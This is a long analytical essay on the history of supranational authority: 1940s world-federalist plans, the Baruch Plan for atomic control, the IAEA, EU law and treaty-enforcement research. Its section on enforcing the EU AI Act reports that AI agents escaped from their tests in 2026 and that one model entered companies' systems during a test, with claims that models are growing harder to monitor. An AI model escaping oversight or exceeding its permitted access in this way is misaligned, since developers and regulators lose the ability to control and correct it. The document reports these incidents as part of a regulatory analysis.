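Carl Van Doren, a biographer of Benjamin Franklin, compared world government to the American founding in *The Great Rehearsal* (1948). The book is mostly a narrative of the Philadelphia convention and the ratification debates, but Van Doren used the title and preface to present 1787 as a rehearsal for a federal government of nations. In this comparison, the UN is like Congress under the Articles of Confederation. It is a useful first step, but it cannot tax or act directly on individuals and has to ask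 governments for everything. Van Doren thought readers would find all the arguments for and against a world government in the quarrels of 1787.

The UN does resemble the old Congress in money and direct power. The resemblance is weaker for the Security Council, which can order sanctions against most of the world's states, a power the old Congress lacked. The larger problem is that Van Doren chose a federation that succeeded. The federation of Central America, whose founders had also studied the United States Constitution, fell apart within two decades, and Gran Colombia, the union of Colombia, Venezuela and Ecuador, lasted little more than a decade.

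Robert Hutchins, who headed the University of Chicago, chaired the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, which worked from 1945 to 1949 (Bravo 2009, *Philosophy in Action*). Its draft of March 1948 provided for a world convention with one delegate for every million people. The convention would elect a president and a legislature of 99 members, nine from each of nine regions and eighteen from anywhere. A "tribune of the people" would speak for minorities. The federal government would tax, issue money and regulate trade between regions, and the draft declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race.

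The Chicago group wanted a world government with broad powers because they thought one that only kept the peace would preserve existing injustices and give poor countries no reason to obey it. Most American federalists thought such a government would never win consent. They wanted a world authority that could control arms and stop wars but would otherwise leave nations alone. The dispute is hard to settle because both objections were probably right.

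Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, wrote the most careful version of the limited plan. Their *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) rewrites the UN Charter article by article. All states would disarm completely over about a decade, under UN inspection, and a world police force would replace their armies. The General Assembly would make binding law on disarmament, and UN courts would try people who broke it. An executive council with no veto, responsible to the Assembly, would replace the Security Council. By the definitions used here, this is a federation, though one with very few powers.

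Clark and Sohn proposed to settle the quarrel over votes by allocating Assembly seats in steps according to population. The four most populous countries, China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States, would each have thirty representatives, and other countries would have fewer, down to one for the smallest. Strict proportion would have given China and India well over a third of the seats, while one vote for each state would have let a minority of the world's people outvote the rest. The steps gave the United States as many seats as China, which had nearly four times as many people. Even so, the two superpowers together would have held only sixty seats out of several hundred, and neither had shown any wish to be outvoted on its own army. Clark and Sohn knew this and required ratification by five-sixths of the world's nations, including all the largest, so any great power could still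 have kept the plan from starting.

### A movement that lost its Congress

The political movement grew very fast, but it had been dead for years by the time Clark and Sohn published. Yoder reports that 53 of the 65 congressional candidates who answered a 1946 questionnaire favoured turning the UN into a federation with majority rule. In February 1947 five groups merged in North Carolina as the United World Federalists, and by 1949 they had 45,000 paying members in 720 chapters. By 1948 one lobbyist, Robert Lee Humber, had persuaded sixteen state legislatures to ask for world federation. Connecticut's voters endorsed it that autumn by 130,548 to 11,467.

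In June 1949 eight thousand people attended a rally at Madison Square Garden in support of a resolution before Congress that would have made it a goal of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation. Twenty-two senators and more than a hundred members of the House sponsored the resolution, including the future presidents John Kennedy and Gerald Ford, who were then in the House.

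Most of this support required little commitment. The 65 candidates were only those who had replied. The resolution named a distant aim and did not bind anyone to a constitution. A 1946 Gallup poll found 52% in favour of giving up national armed forces for an international police force and 24% against, but people who favoured a police force would not necessarily accept a legislature in which foreigners have most of the votes. Time's *Freedom from Attack*, a magazine essay on international policing, said that a real world government would have to tax and jail people, and judged Americans far from ready for anything of the kind.

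Congress held hearings on the resolution but did not pass it. In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and American troops went to fight there. Anti-communist and patriotic groups accused the federalists of disloyalty, and many of the legislatures that had endorsed world federation rescinded their resolutions. Meyer joined the CIA in 1951.

Yoder puts much of the blame on the federalists themselves. They had argued that nationalism was the danger and the nation-state had failed, but under attack they began to defend the UN as a tool for restraining the Soviet Union. In his view this conceded the argument to the nationalists and reflected American liberals' habit of suspending their principles whenever times are hard. His description of what they did seems fair, but it does not explain much. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, gives a simpler explanation, that neither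 Washington nor Moscow was willing to give up its sovereignty and that this was obvious to everyone once the Cold War began. Moscow radio had already called Meyer the fig leaf of American imperialism. Both governments would still have refused if the federalists had kept to their principles.

### Niebuhr's objection and the reply

The best-known critic of the federalists was Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian with great influence on American foreign policy. He was not a nationalist, and in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944) he had written of a world community "toward which all historical forces seem to be driving us". In April 1949 he published "The Illusion of World Government" in *Foreign Affairs*.

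Niebuhr argued there that only a tyrant can create a government by decree, and that a government can do only a limited amount to hold a community together. In his view, a constitution works because people already feel bound to one another and are used to obeying a common authority. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers, but they cannot make everyone else consent. He pointed out that the Americans of 1787 set out to form a "more perfect" union, which means they already had one, and that they had made it by fighting a common enemy.

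Niebuhr then looked for forces that might hold the whole world together. He found some economic dependence, a thin sense of moral obligation and a shared fear of atomic war. That fear was the federalists' strongest argument, but Niebuhr thought they misread it. He argued that people fear destruction by a particular enemy more than destruction in general. He knew of many communities that had formed out of fear of a common enemy, but none that had formed because their members feared each other. He concluded that the need for a world government did not show that anyone could create one.

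Others made similar points. Lovin, in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, quotes Niebuhr's remark in The Nation that communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before anyone thought of rewriting their terms by contract. Niebuhr added there that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian, which was awkward for those who said they wanted to include Russia. Fagley, in *World Government vs. World Community*, argued in religious terms that sovereignty is a symptom of greed and pride, so a world monopoly of force would be unjust unless shared values came first. In The Spectator's *Factors of Cohesion*, an American who preferred Burke's view of politics to Jefferson's wrote that a world community must grow and that the wartime alliance should be its nucleus.

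The federalists replied to Niebuhr that political institutions also shape communities. The philosopher Susanne Langer argued in *World Law and World Reform* that people attach their moral feelings to political institutions because these are their steadiest symbols of moral values. "Our interests are global, our consciences are tribal", she wrote, and she thought consciences stayed tribal partly because the only institutions worth loyalty were national. On this view, a world community could not come first, because a world government would have to produce it. Supporters of a limited federation added that a body controlling only weapons needs much less fellow feeling than one that taxes incomes or runs schools.

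American history gives some support to each side. Many people in 1787 thought of Virginia or Massachusetts as their country, and two generations of common elections, courts and armies did a good deal to change that, but those institutions did not stop eleven states from seceding. Langer's argument shows how a world government might strengthen a community once the government existed, but Niebuhr was asking how such a government could start. The appeal to limited powers is weaker than it looks, because governments guard control of weapons more closely than any other power. Niebuhr's argument also has a gap, because he gave no way to tell how much community is enough. Craig records that by about 1960 both Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, the realist who had dismissed the American founding as a model for nations, had come to think that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, though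 neither had found a way to create one.

### The plan to own the dangerous work

While federalists debated whether a world government should have general powers or only control weapons, American officials were designing an authority for atomic energy alone. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. The State Department had to prepare an American position, and a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a public power company in Tennessee, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was its only physicist. The consultants finished what is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report in less than eight weeks.

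In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance. They argued that making fuel for a power station and making fuel for a bomb involve mostly the same process, so inspectors would have to judge the operators' intentions. A single plant separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to pry into industrial secrets and question people of every rank. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and be unable to look for factories that used principles they had never heard of.

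They thought the worst difficulty was political. If nations could lawfully own the mines and plants, each would compete for them and suspect the others of preparing to cheat, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants therefore proposed to take all dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate every plant that could make bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. They counted an activity as dangerous if it helped to provide the raw material, produce plutonium or enriched uranium, or build the weapon. Other activities, including medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations, would stay open to governments and companies under licence.

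Ownership was meant to make inspection easy. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to find out what the uranium was for. The Authority's staff would also be good at finding violations because they would be doing the most advanced work in the field. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that controlling uranium was enough to control atomic energy. The consultants admitted that the task would be vastly harder if anyone could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

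The Acheson–Lilienthal Report was too hopeful that the Authority could "denature" plutonium and enriched uranium, by adding other isotopes of the same element to make them unsuitable for bombs, and then let private operators use them in power stations. Denaturing later proved to be a poor safeguard for plutonium.

The report proposes no punishment for violators. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations so that no country had a decisive share. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would know at once, and they would have plants of their own and months to arm. As this account uses the terms, the Authority would have been a supranational body with power over firms, but not a federation, because it could neither tax people nor make law outside its one subject. It would still have had more control over a single industry than any international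 organisation before or since.

### Baruch's speech

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN commission, which he did in a speech on 14 June 1946. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the proposal revolutionary. Most of it came from the consultants, but Baruch made an addition of his own and loosened their demand for outright ownership, speaking instead of "managerial control or ownership" and of various forms of "dominion" over mines.

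In the text given by Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for possessing a bomb or bomb material without a licence, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its permission. Individuals could be liable, as at the Nuremberg trials. Since the Security Council would have to act against an offending state, Baruch said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He wanted to remove the veto for this subject only. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate.

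Acheson thought the promise of swift punishment added nothing to the treaty and would probably lose Soviet consent. The great powers could already deal with a small country that broke the rules under the existing Charter, while punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would mean a world war, whether or not there had been a vote first. In 1787, Hamilton had made the same argument about coercing American states. Baruch argued that the American public would not give up the bomb for a promise without penalties, and he may have been right about the public.

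The order of the steps mattered at least as much as the veto. Barnard and colleagues had wanted the Authority to first survey and control raw materials everywhere, then take over production plants, and finally weapons research. American secrets would pass to it in matching stages. They left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and they assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the bombs and plants would still be on American soil. Baruch was more definite but less generous, proposing that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control, with punishments, was in effective operation.

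Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign geologists and put its uranium under outside control at the beginning, and the United States would give up its weapons at the end. This order had a practical reason, since surveys and plants take years to organise while a bomb can be dismantled in days. But a Soviet planner could see that the American government would have a large say in when control was adequate.

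### Gromyko's reversal of the order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). Governments would renounce the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six months, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Two committees would meanwhile study how to exchange scientific information and prevent misuse. Gromyko also said that "the veto should be retained in any circumstances."

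Under this plan the United States, the only country with bombs, would have to destroy them before it knew what the controls would be. National legislatures would punish offenders. Gromyko explained in July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions on a state, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. He told the commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace. In a later debate recorded by the United Nations, a speaker described the Soviet offer as a ban "without effective means of enforcing such prohibition". It was a fair description, though the consultants had also doubted that inspectors could enforce a ban.

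The two sides came somewhat closer over the autumn. By December both Gromyko and Molotov, the foreign minister, accepted that the control agency could take its daily decisions by majority, with no veto over inspections. The two sides still disagreed over the veto on punishment. Baruch forced a decision, and on 30 December 1946 the commission adopted an 85-page report containing his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote for the New York Herald Tribune as a triumph for the American plan. The Dutch delegate had suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have put the extent of agreement on record, but dropped the idea.

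The report also noted that a grave violation might give other states the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which no veto can block. If so, Baruch needed his clause less than he supposed, because the United States could have acted with its allies without the Council's approval.

The report had no effect because it went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto applied. According to the United Nations record, Gromyko told the Council that the proposals were one-sided and came from a wish to secure a monopoly of atomic energy production. In June 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic inspection of plants that states declared, but still refused international ownership. In 1948 the United States moved to suspend the commission's work, over the protests of the Ukrainian delegate. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan that year without any means of carrying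 it out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

Gromyko's objection to a monopoly would have applied equally to the Acheson–Lilienthal version, under which foreigners would have owned Soviet mines and moved around Soviet territory. Stalin's government did not allow even its allies to do that. This weakens the argument by Baruch's critics that his punishment clause and showdown wrecked a proposal Moscow might otherwise have discussed, although the quarrel over the veto did take up most of the public debate.

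Another explanation is that the United States asked for too much while it held the only bombs. It tested two of them at Bikini in the Pacific in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, and in August Congress passed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic information even with Britain. Many officials also believed the monopoly would last. Barnard and colleagues reported estimates of five to twenty years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run American wartime science, told the government in 1944 to expect three or four. If officials had believed the shorter estimate, they would have had more reason to make concessions early.

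The third account is that Stalin intended to build the bomb whatever anyone offered. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had spies inside the American programme, so the secrets that Washington proposed to release in stages were worth less to him than it thought. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, though they did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

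The documents make this last account the most persuasive, but they don't quite prove it, because the Americans never made an offer that tested it. A fair test would have been something like an early freeze on bomb production in return for early access to Soviet mines. Even that would have faced the problem both plans shared, which was that someone had to give up a real advantage before the Authority existed to protect them, and neither government trusted the other enough to go first.

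### An agency without the monopoly

President Eisenhower returned to the subject in a speech to the General Assembly in December 1953, after both countries had tested thermonuclear devices. He proposed an agency that would collect some of governments' uranium and fissile material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. He hoped these contributions would gradually reduce the stocks available for weapons. The plan required no agreement about the bombs themselves, which is largely why the Soviet Union, after some resistance, could accept it.

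Negotiators approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957, with headquarters in Vienna. Member states kept their mines, plants and weapons. The agency uses accounts, seals and visits to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons, but it can inspect only where a state has asked for its help or otherwise accepted these safeguards. It was also supposed to become a bank for nuclear fuel, but governments deposited very little, and the United States preferred to supply other countries under its own agreements.

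This was close to the arrangement that Barnard and his colleagues had unanimously rejected, in which inspectors visited plants that nations owned, and at first it covered far fewer plants than they had in mind. Within those limits, the inspectors have strong rights of access. If they find a breach, the agency's board can cut off assistance and ask for its materials back, and a majority of the board can outvote the state. The board can also report the state to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

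## Where binding rules between states have held, 1951–2026

In April 1951, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to put their coal and steel industries under an international authority, something no government has ever done with its uranium mines. Their motive was much like that of the American atomic planners, since countries used coal and steel to make weapons. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, had said that pooling them would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The community they founded grew into the European Union, the only strong supranational order in the world. Nearly all other binding rules between states come from ordinary treaties, which have a much patchier record.

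### A High Authority for coal and steel

The Treaty of Paris created a High Authority of nine people who could not take instructions from any government and who decided by majority. It dealt with companies directly and could fine a steelmaker for joining a cartel, refuse a merger and, with the governments' consent, set production quotas in a crisis. It also had its own tax, a levy of up to 1% on the value of coal and steel production, whereas the American Congress of the 1780s had no power to tax. Companies and governments could challenge its decisions before a court in Luxembourg, and an assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss the High Authority by a two-thirds vote. Unlike the Atomic Development Authority that American officials had designed in 1946, the High Authority owned no mines or plants.

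The High Authority depended on governments more than the treaty suggested. In 1959, when cheap oil had left large stocks of unsold coal at the pits, the High Authority asked ministers to declare a crisis so that it could limit production. They refused, and each government protected its own miners. Governments did not let the European Commission, which had inherited the High Authority's powers, impose compulsory quotas on steel until 1980.

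The six countries extended the arrangement to most of the economy in the Treaty of Rome (1957), but they were more cautious this time. The Commission would propose and enforce laws, while national ministers kept the power to pass them.

### Two small lawsuits

In September 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical used in glue from West Germany. Dutch customs charged 8% duty, up from 3% when the Treaty of Rome took effect, although the treaty forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods. Under ordinary international law only another government could have complained. The firm went to a Dutch tariff court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether a private company could rely on the treaty. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that it could not.

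The Court ruled for the company in February 1963. It called the Community "a new legal order of international law" and held that a clear and unconditional treaty rule gives individuals rights that national courts must protect, a principle lawyers call direct effect.

The Court of Justice held in *Costa v ENEL* (July 1964) that European law prevails over national law, even when the national law is newer, so a parliament cannot cancel a right under European law by passing a later statute. The court reasoned that the same rule would otherwise have different effects in different countries. Italy's constitutional court had just ruled that a newer Italian law prevails over an older treaty. The case arose when Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in an electricity company, refused to pay a bill of less than 2,000 lire to ENEL, the state firm that had taken over the industry. He claimed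 that the nationalisation broke the Treaty of Rome.

The American framers wrote the supremacy of federal law into their Constitution, whereas European judges inferred the supremacy of European law from the treaty's purpose. National courts were slow to accept it, and France's highest administrative court did not do so until 1989.

These rulings gave Europe much of what Hamilton wanted from federal law. A government that breaks European law has to defy its own judges. The plaintiff is often a business with money at stake, so enforcement doesn't have to wait for another government to complain. The Commission can also sue a member state, and the Court can fine it. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused, and the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

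### Outvoting a government

The Treaty of Rome provided for more majority voting among ministers from 1966. President Charles de Gaulle of France objected and withdrew his ministers from meetings for six months. The other members then informally agreed to keep talking whenever a member said a very important interest was at stake. In practice, this gave each government a veto for most of the next twenty years, until the members agreed in 1986 to use majority votes to build a single market.

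Most EU laws now pass the Council, where the governments vote, if 55% of the states (15 of 27) support them and those states have at least 65% of the Union's population. Blocking a law takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot do it alone. The directly elected European Parliament usually has to agree as well.

The EU's June 2024 vote on a law to restore damaged natural habitats was unusually close. Twenty governments voted for it, well above the fifteen required, but they represented about 66% of the EU's population, only one point more than they needed. Finland, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden voted against, and Belgium abstained, which has the same effect as a no. Austria's environment minister voted yes against her chancellor's wishes. If she had abstained, the share would have fallen by about two points to 64%, and the law would have failed. It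 now binds Italy and Poland as fully as the governments that voted for it.

### What Europe did not copy from 1787

The Union has no general power to tax. Its budget is about 1% of its members' income, while the American federal government's is more than a fifth of national income. It receives customs duties, but the largest share of its revenue comes from national treasuries under a formula that every member must approve. This resembles the requisitions that Congress made on the American states in the 1780s, which often went unpaid, but the Union's members do pay. They get subsidies and a market in return, and a government that withheld its contribution would be taken to the Court.

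The European Union has no army. Its six founding members signed a treaty in 1952 to merge their forces, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954. EU missions still borrow soldiers from member states, which decide on foreign and defence policy almost entirely by unanimity.

The Union also lacks a demos, a people who see themselves as one political community and therefore accept being outvoted by one another. Many democratic objections to supranational rule start from this lack. In 2004 the governments signed a Constitution for Europe, which would have put the supremacy of EU law into the treaty text for the first time. All 25 members had to ratify it. French voters rejected it by 55% to 45% on 29 May 2005, and Dutch voters by about 62% to 38% three days later. Under a rule like the nine-of-thirteen clause of 1787, the others could have gone ahead without them. Instead the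 governments moved most of the institutional changes into the Treaty of Lisbon, in force since 2009, and dropped the word "constitution" and the supremacy clause. Neither the French nor the Dutch government held a second referendum.

National judges have not fully accepted that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the European Central Bank had failed to show that its purchases of government bonds were proportionate. The Court of Justice had already approved the programme, but the German judges held that its ruling exceeded its powers and did not bind them. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank justified the purchases within three months. The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission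 opened a case against Germany in 2021 and dropped it when the government promised to respect the supremacy of EU law. Who decides the limits of EU power remains unsettled, but the dispute has stayed manageable because neither side has forced a final decision.

Members can also leave the European Union. The British voted to do so in June 2016 by 52% to 48%, and the United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020 after long negotiations over money, citizens' rights and the Irish border. Nobody proposed keeping it in by force, as Lincoln did with the seceding Southern states in 1861. The right to leave has not made the rules worthless. Only the United Kingdom has used it so far, and for most members losing access to the single market would do more harm than obeying an unwelcome law.

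### AI law that a supranational body can enforce

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act applies directly to companies, including developers based outside the EU that offer a model there, but it excludes military and national-security uses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

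The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office deals with general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most other AI systems. The maximum fine for a company is a share of its worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

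| Who has the duty | Who can fine | Maximum fine | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% or €15 million | August 2026 |
| Providers and users of banned systems | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | 7% or €35 million | August 2025, six months after the first bans took effect; December 2026 for the ban on sexual images made without consent |
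| Providers of chatbots and image generators, which need labels | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | 3% or €15 million | August 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Mainly national authorities | 3% or €15 million | December 2027, or August 2028 if built into regulated products |

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can also enforce the new ban on sexual images directly in court, an example of direct effect. An amending law of July 2026 set the late dates for high-risk systems, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A supranational legislature can update or postpone its rules without a new treaty.

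The European Commission can fine a model developer without the approval of any member government. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, it must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU can also bar a model that breaks the rules from its market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

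So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests, sent to some leading developers among others, about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he was closer to the events as a lawyer for developers.

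The AI Office's first serious case concerned agents that escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and whether any took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

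Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings against both companies were expected in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. No developer of a general-purpose model is known to have paid a fine under the Act.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that they apply from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the escapes as a failure of the risk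 assessment that developers must carry out for their internal research. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and no one has yet brought a case before it.

The AI Office also employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, which Benifei considers far too few. Uuk summarises an open letter that criticises the strictest duties for relying on what developers declare about themselves and calls for the capacity to check their figures on computing power and test results. The EU also does not control access to the models. The New Indian Express reports that American export controls delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

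The American government may retaliate too. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened major consequences (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Legal experts have questioned the reach of the Commission's powers for other reasons. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, links their doubts to a series of incidents, which by September included a Google model entering three companies' systems during a test.

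The Act is good evidence that governments can give a supranational body legal power over foreign AI companies. Four months of letters provide little evidence of whether that power works. The power depends on the size of the European market, so it is weakest against a model that a company builds abroad and never sells in Europe.

### What treaties achieve on average

Most proposals for AI would give an international body much less power than the EU has, so the record of ordinary treaties matters at least as much as the EU's. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest review of that record. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. They then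 pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and security mostly did not. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments and officials regarded as normal than through slow legal processes. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature within negotiators' control that showed promise of making the less successful kinds of treaty more effective.

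That last finding gives only limited support to a binding AI charter, because the team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counts naming and shaming as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties, and naming and shaming needs no supranational body. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman tell policymakers only that enforcement "could" help. The sample is also small beside the 250,000 or so treaties in existence, and it leaves out effects that are hard to count, such as preventing a war.

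### Why good compliance can mislead

Some scholars had drawn a more optimistic conclusion from the fact that states keep most of their treaty obligations and rarely face punishment. They argued that breaches come mainly from unclear wording or a lack of money and skilled officials, so help and discussion work better than sanctions. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls this the managerial school.

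Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but denied that this made enforcement unnecessary. States choose which treaties to write and join, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. If a country would have cut its pollution by 10% without a treaty, it can comply fully with one that requires a 10% cut without changing anything. If it instead signs a treaty that requires 40% and manages only 25%, it violates the treaty but pollutes much less than it would have otherwise. A researcher who measured only compliance would rate the first treaty as more successful, even though only the second reduced pollution.

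Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty usually gives each member more to gain by cheating. In simplified form, a self-interested state keeps its promise if

*gain from cheating < chance of getting caught × cost if caught*

If a state gains 10 by cheating and the other members would notice half the time, the loss from being caught has to exceed 20 to deter it. If a deeper treaty doubles the gain, that loss has to exceed 40. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one.

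The managerial school can fairly answer that governments do not always break rules by calculation. A poor country may miss a target because it has no inspectors, and punishing it will not provide them. But this answer is more convincing when all the members want the rule to work than when one of them could gain a large advantage by breaking it.

The same selection problem affects Hoffman's results. Governments may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and trade agreements may do well partly because the countries that sign them want to trade. The averages are a reason to expect little from a treaty without enforcement, but they cannot show that adding enforcement would save a treaty nobody wants. It therefore helps to look at how particular treaties held or failed.

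### The ozone treaty's trade measures

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits ozone-destroying chemicals that were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *Lessons for COP30*, from the environmental site Earth.Org, credits the treaty with phasing out 98% of these chemicals worldwide, while most other environmental treaties have disappointed.

Members may not trade the controlled chemicals, or some products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that refused to join would therefore lose customers and suppliers, and a manufacturer could not escape the limits by moving there and exporting back to members. The penalty for staying out grew with every country that joined, and eventually every state did.

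Other factors besides trade measures contributed to this success. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, expected to sell substitutes. Rich countries paid poorer ones for the cost of switching and gave them ten more years to do it. All of this lowered the gain from cheating. Cheating was also likely to be caught, because the gases stay in the air for decades and researchers can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had begun to rise again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after the news came out.

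The Montreal Protocol has one supranational feature. Once a chemical is listed, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can tighten the limits for everyone, including members that voted no. Adding a chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members have always tightened limits by consensus, but a government has less reason to hold out when it knows the others could outvote it.

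### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make or keep biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, but at about the time the treaty took effect, it was building a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other countries could not prove otherwise until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

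The case fits Downs's argument well. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 because its generals saw little use for them, so the treaty required almost nothing of it. The Soviet Union would have had to give up something it valued, and it cheated because it ran little risk. Inspection would have been hard because much of the same laboratory equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. Governments spent six years discussing a system of visits and declarations anyway, until the United States turned it down in 2001.

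In 2004 the Security Council tried a more supranational method. Its Resolution 1540 ordered every country to pass laws that keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a recent legal study, argues that the convention and this resolution could already support a worldwide duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA, if governments clarified that they do. It also predicts that governments would find even that clarification hard to agree on.

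### A trade court without judges

The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, may have had the strongest court of any worldwide treaty. Panels of experts judged complaints between members, and the loser could appeal to a seven-person Appellate Body. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could raise tariffs on the loser's goods up to a set amount. The organisation had no police and could not impose fines, but losing governments usually changed their laws eventually, often because their exporters would otherwise suffer.

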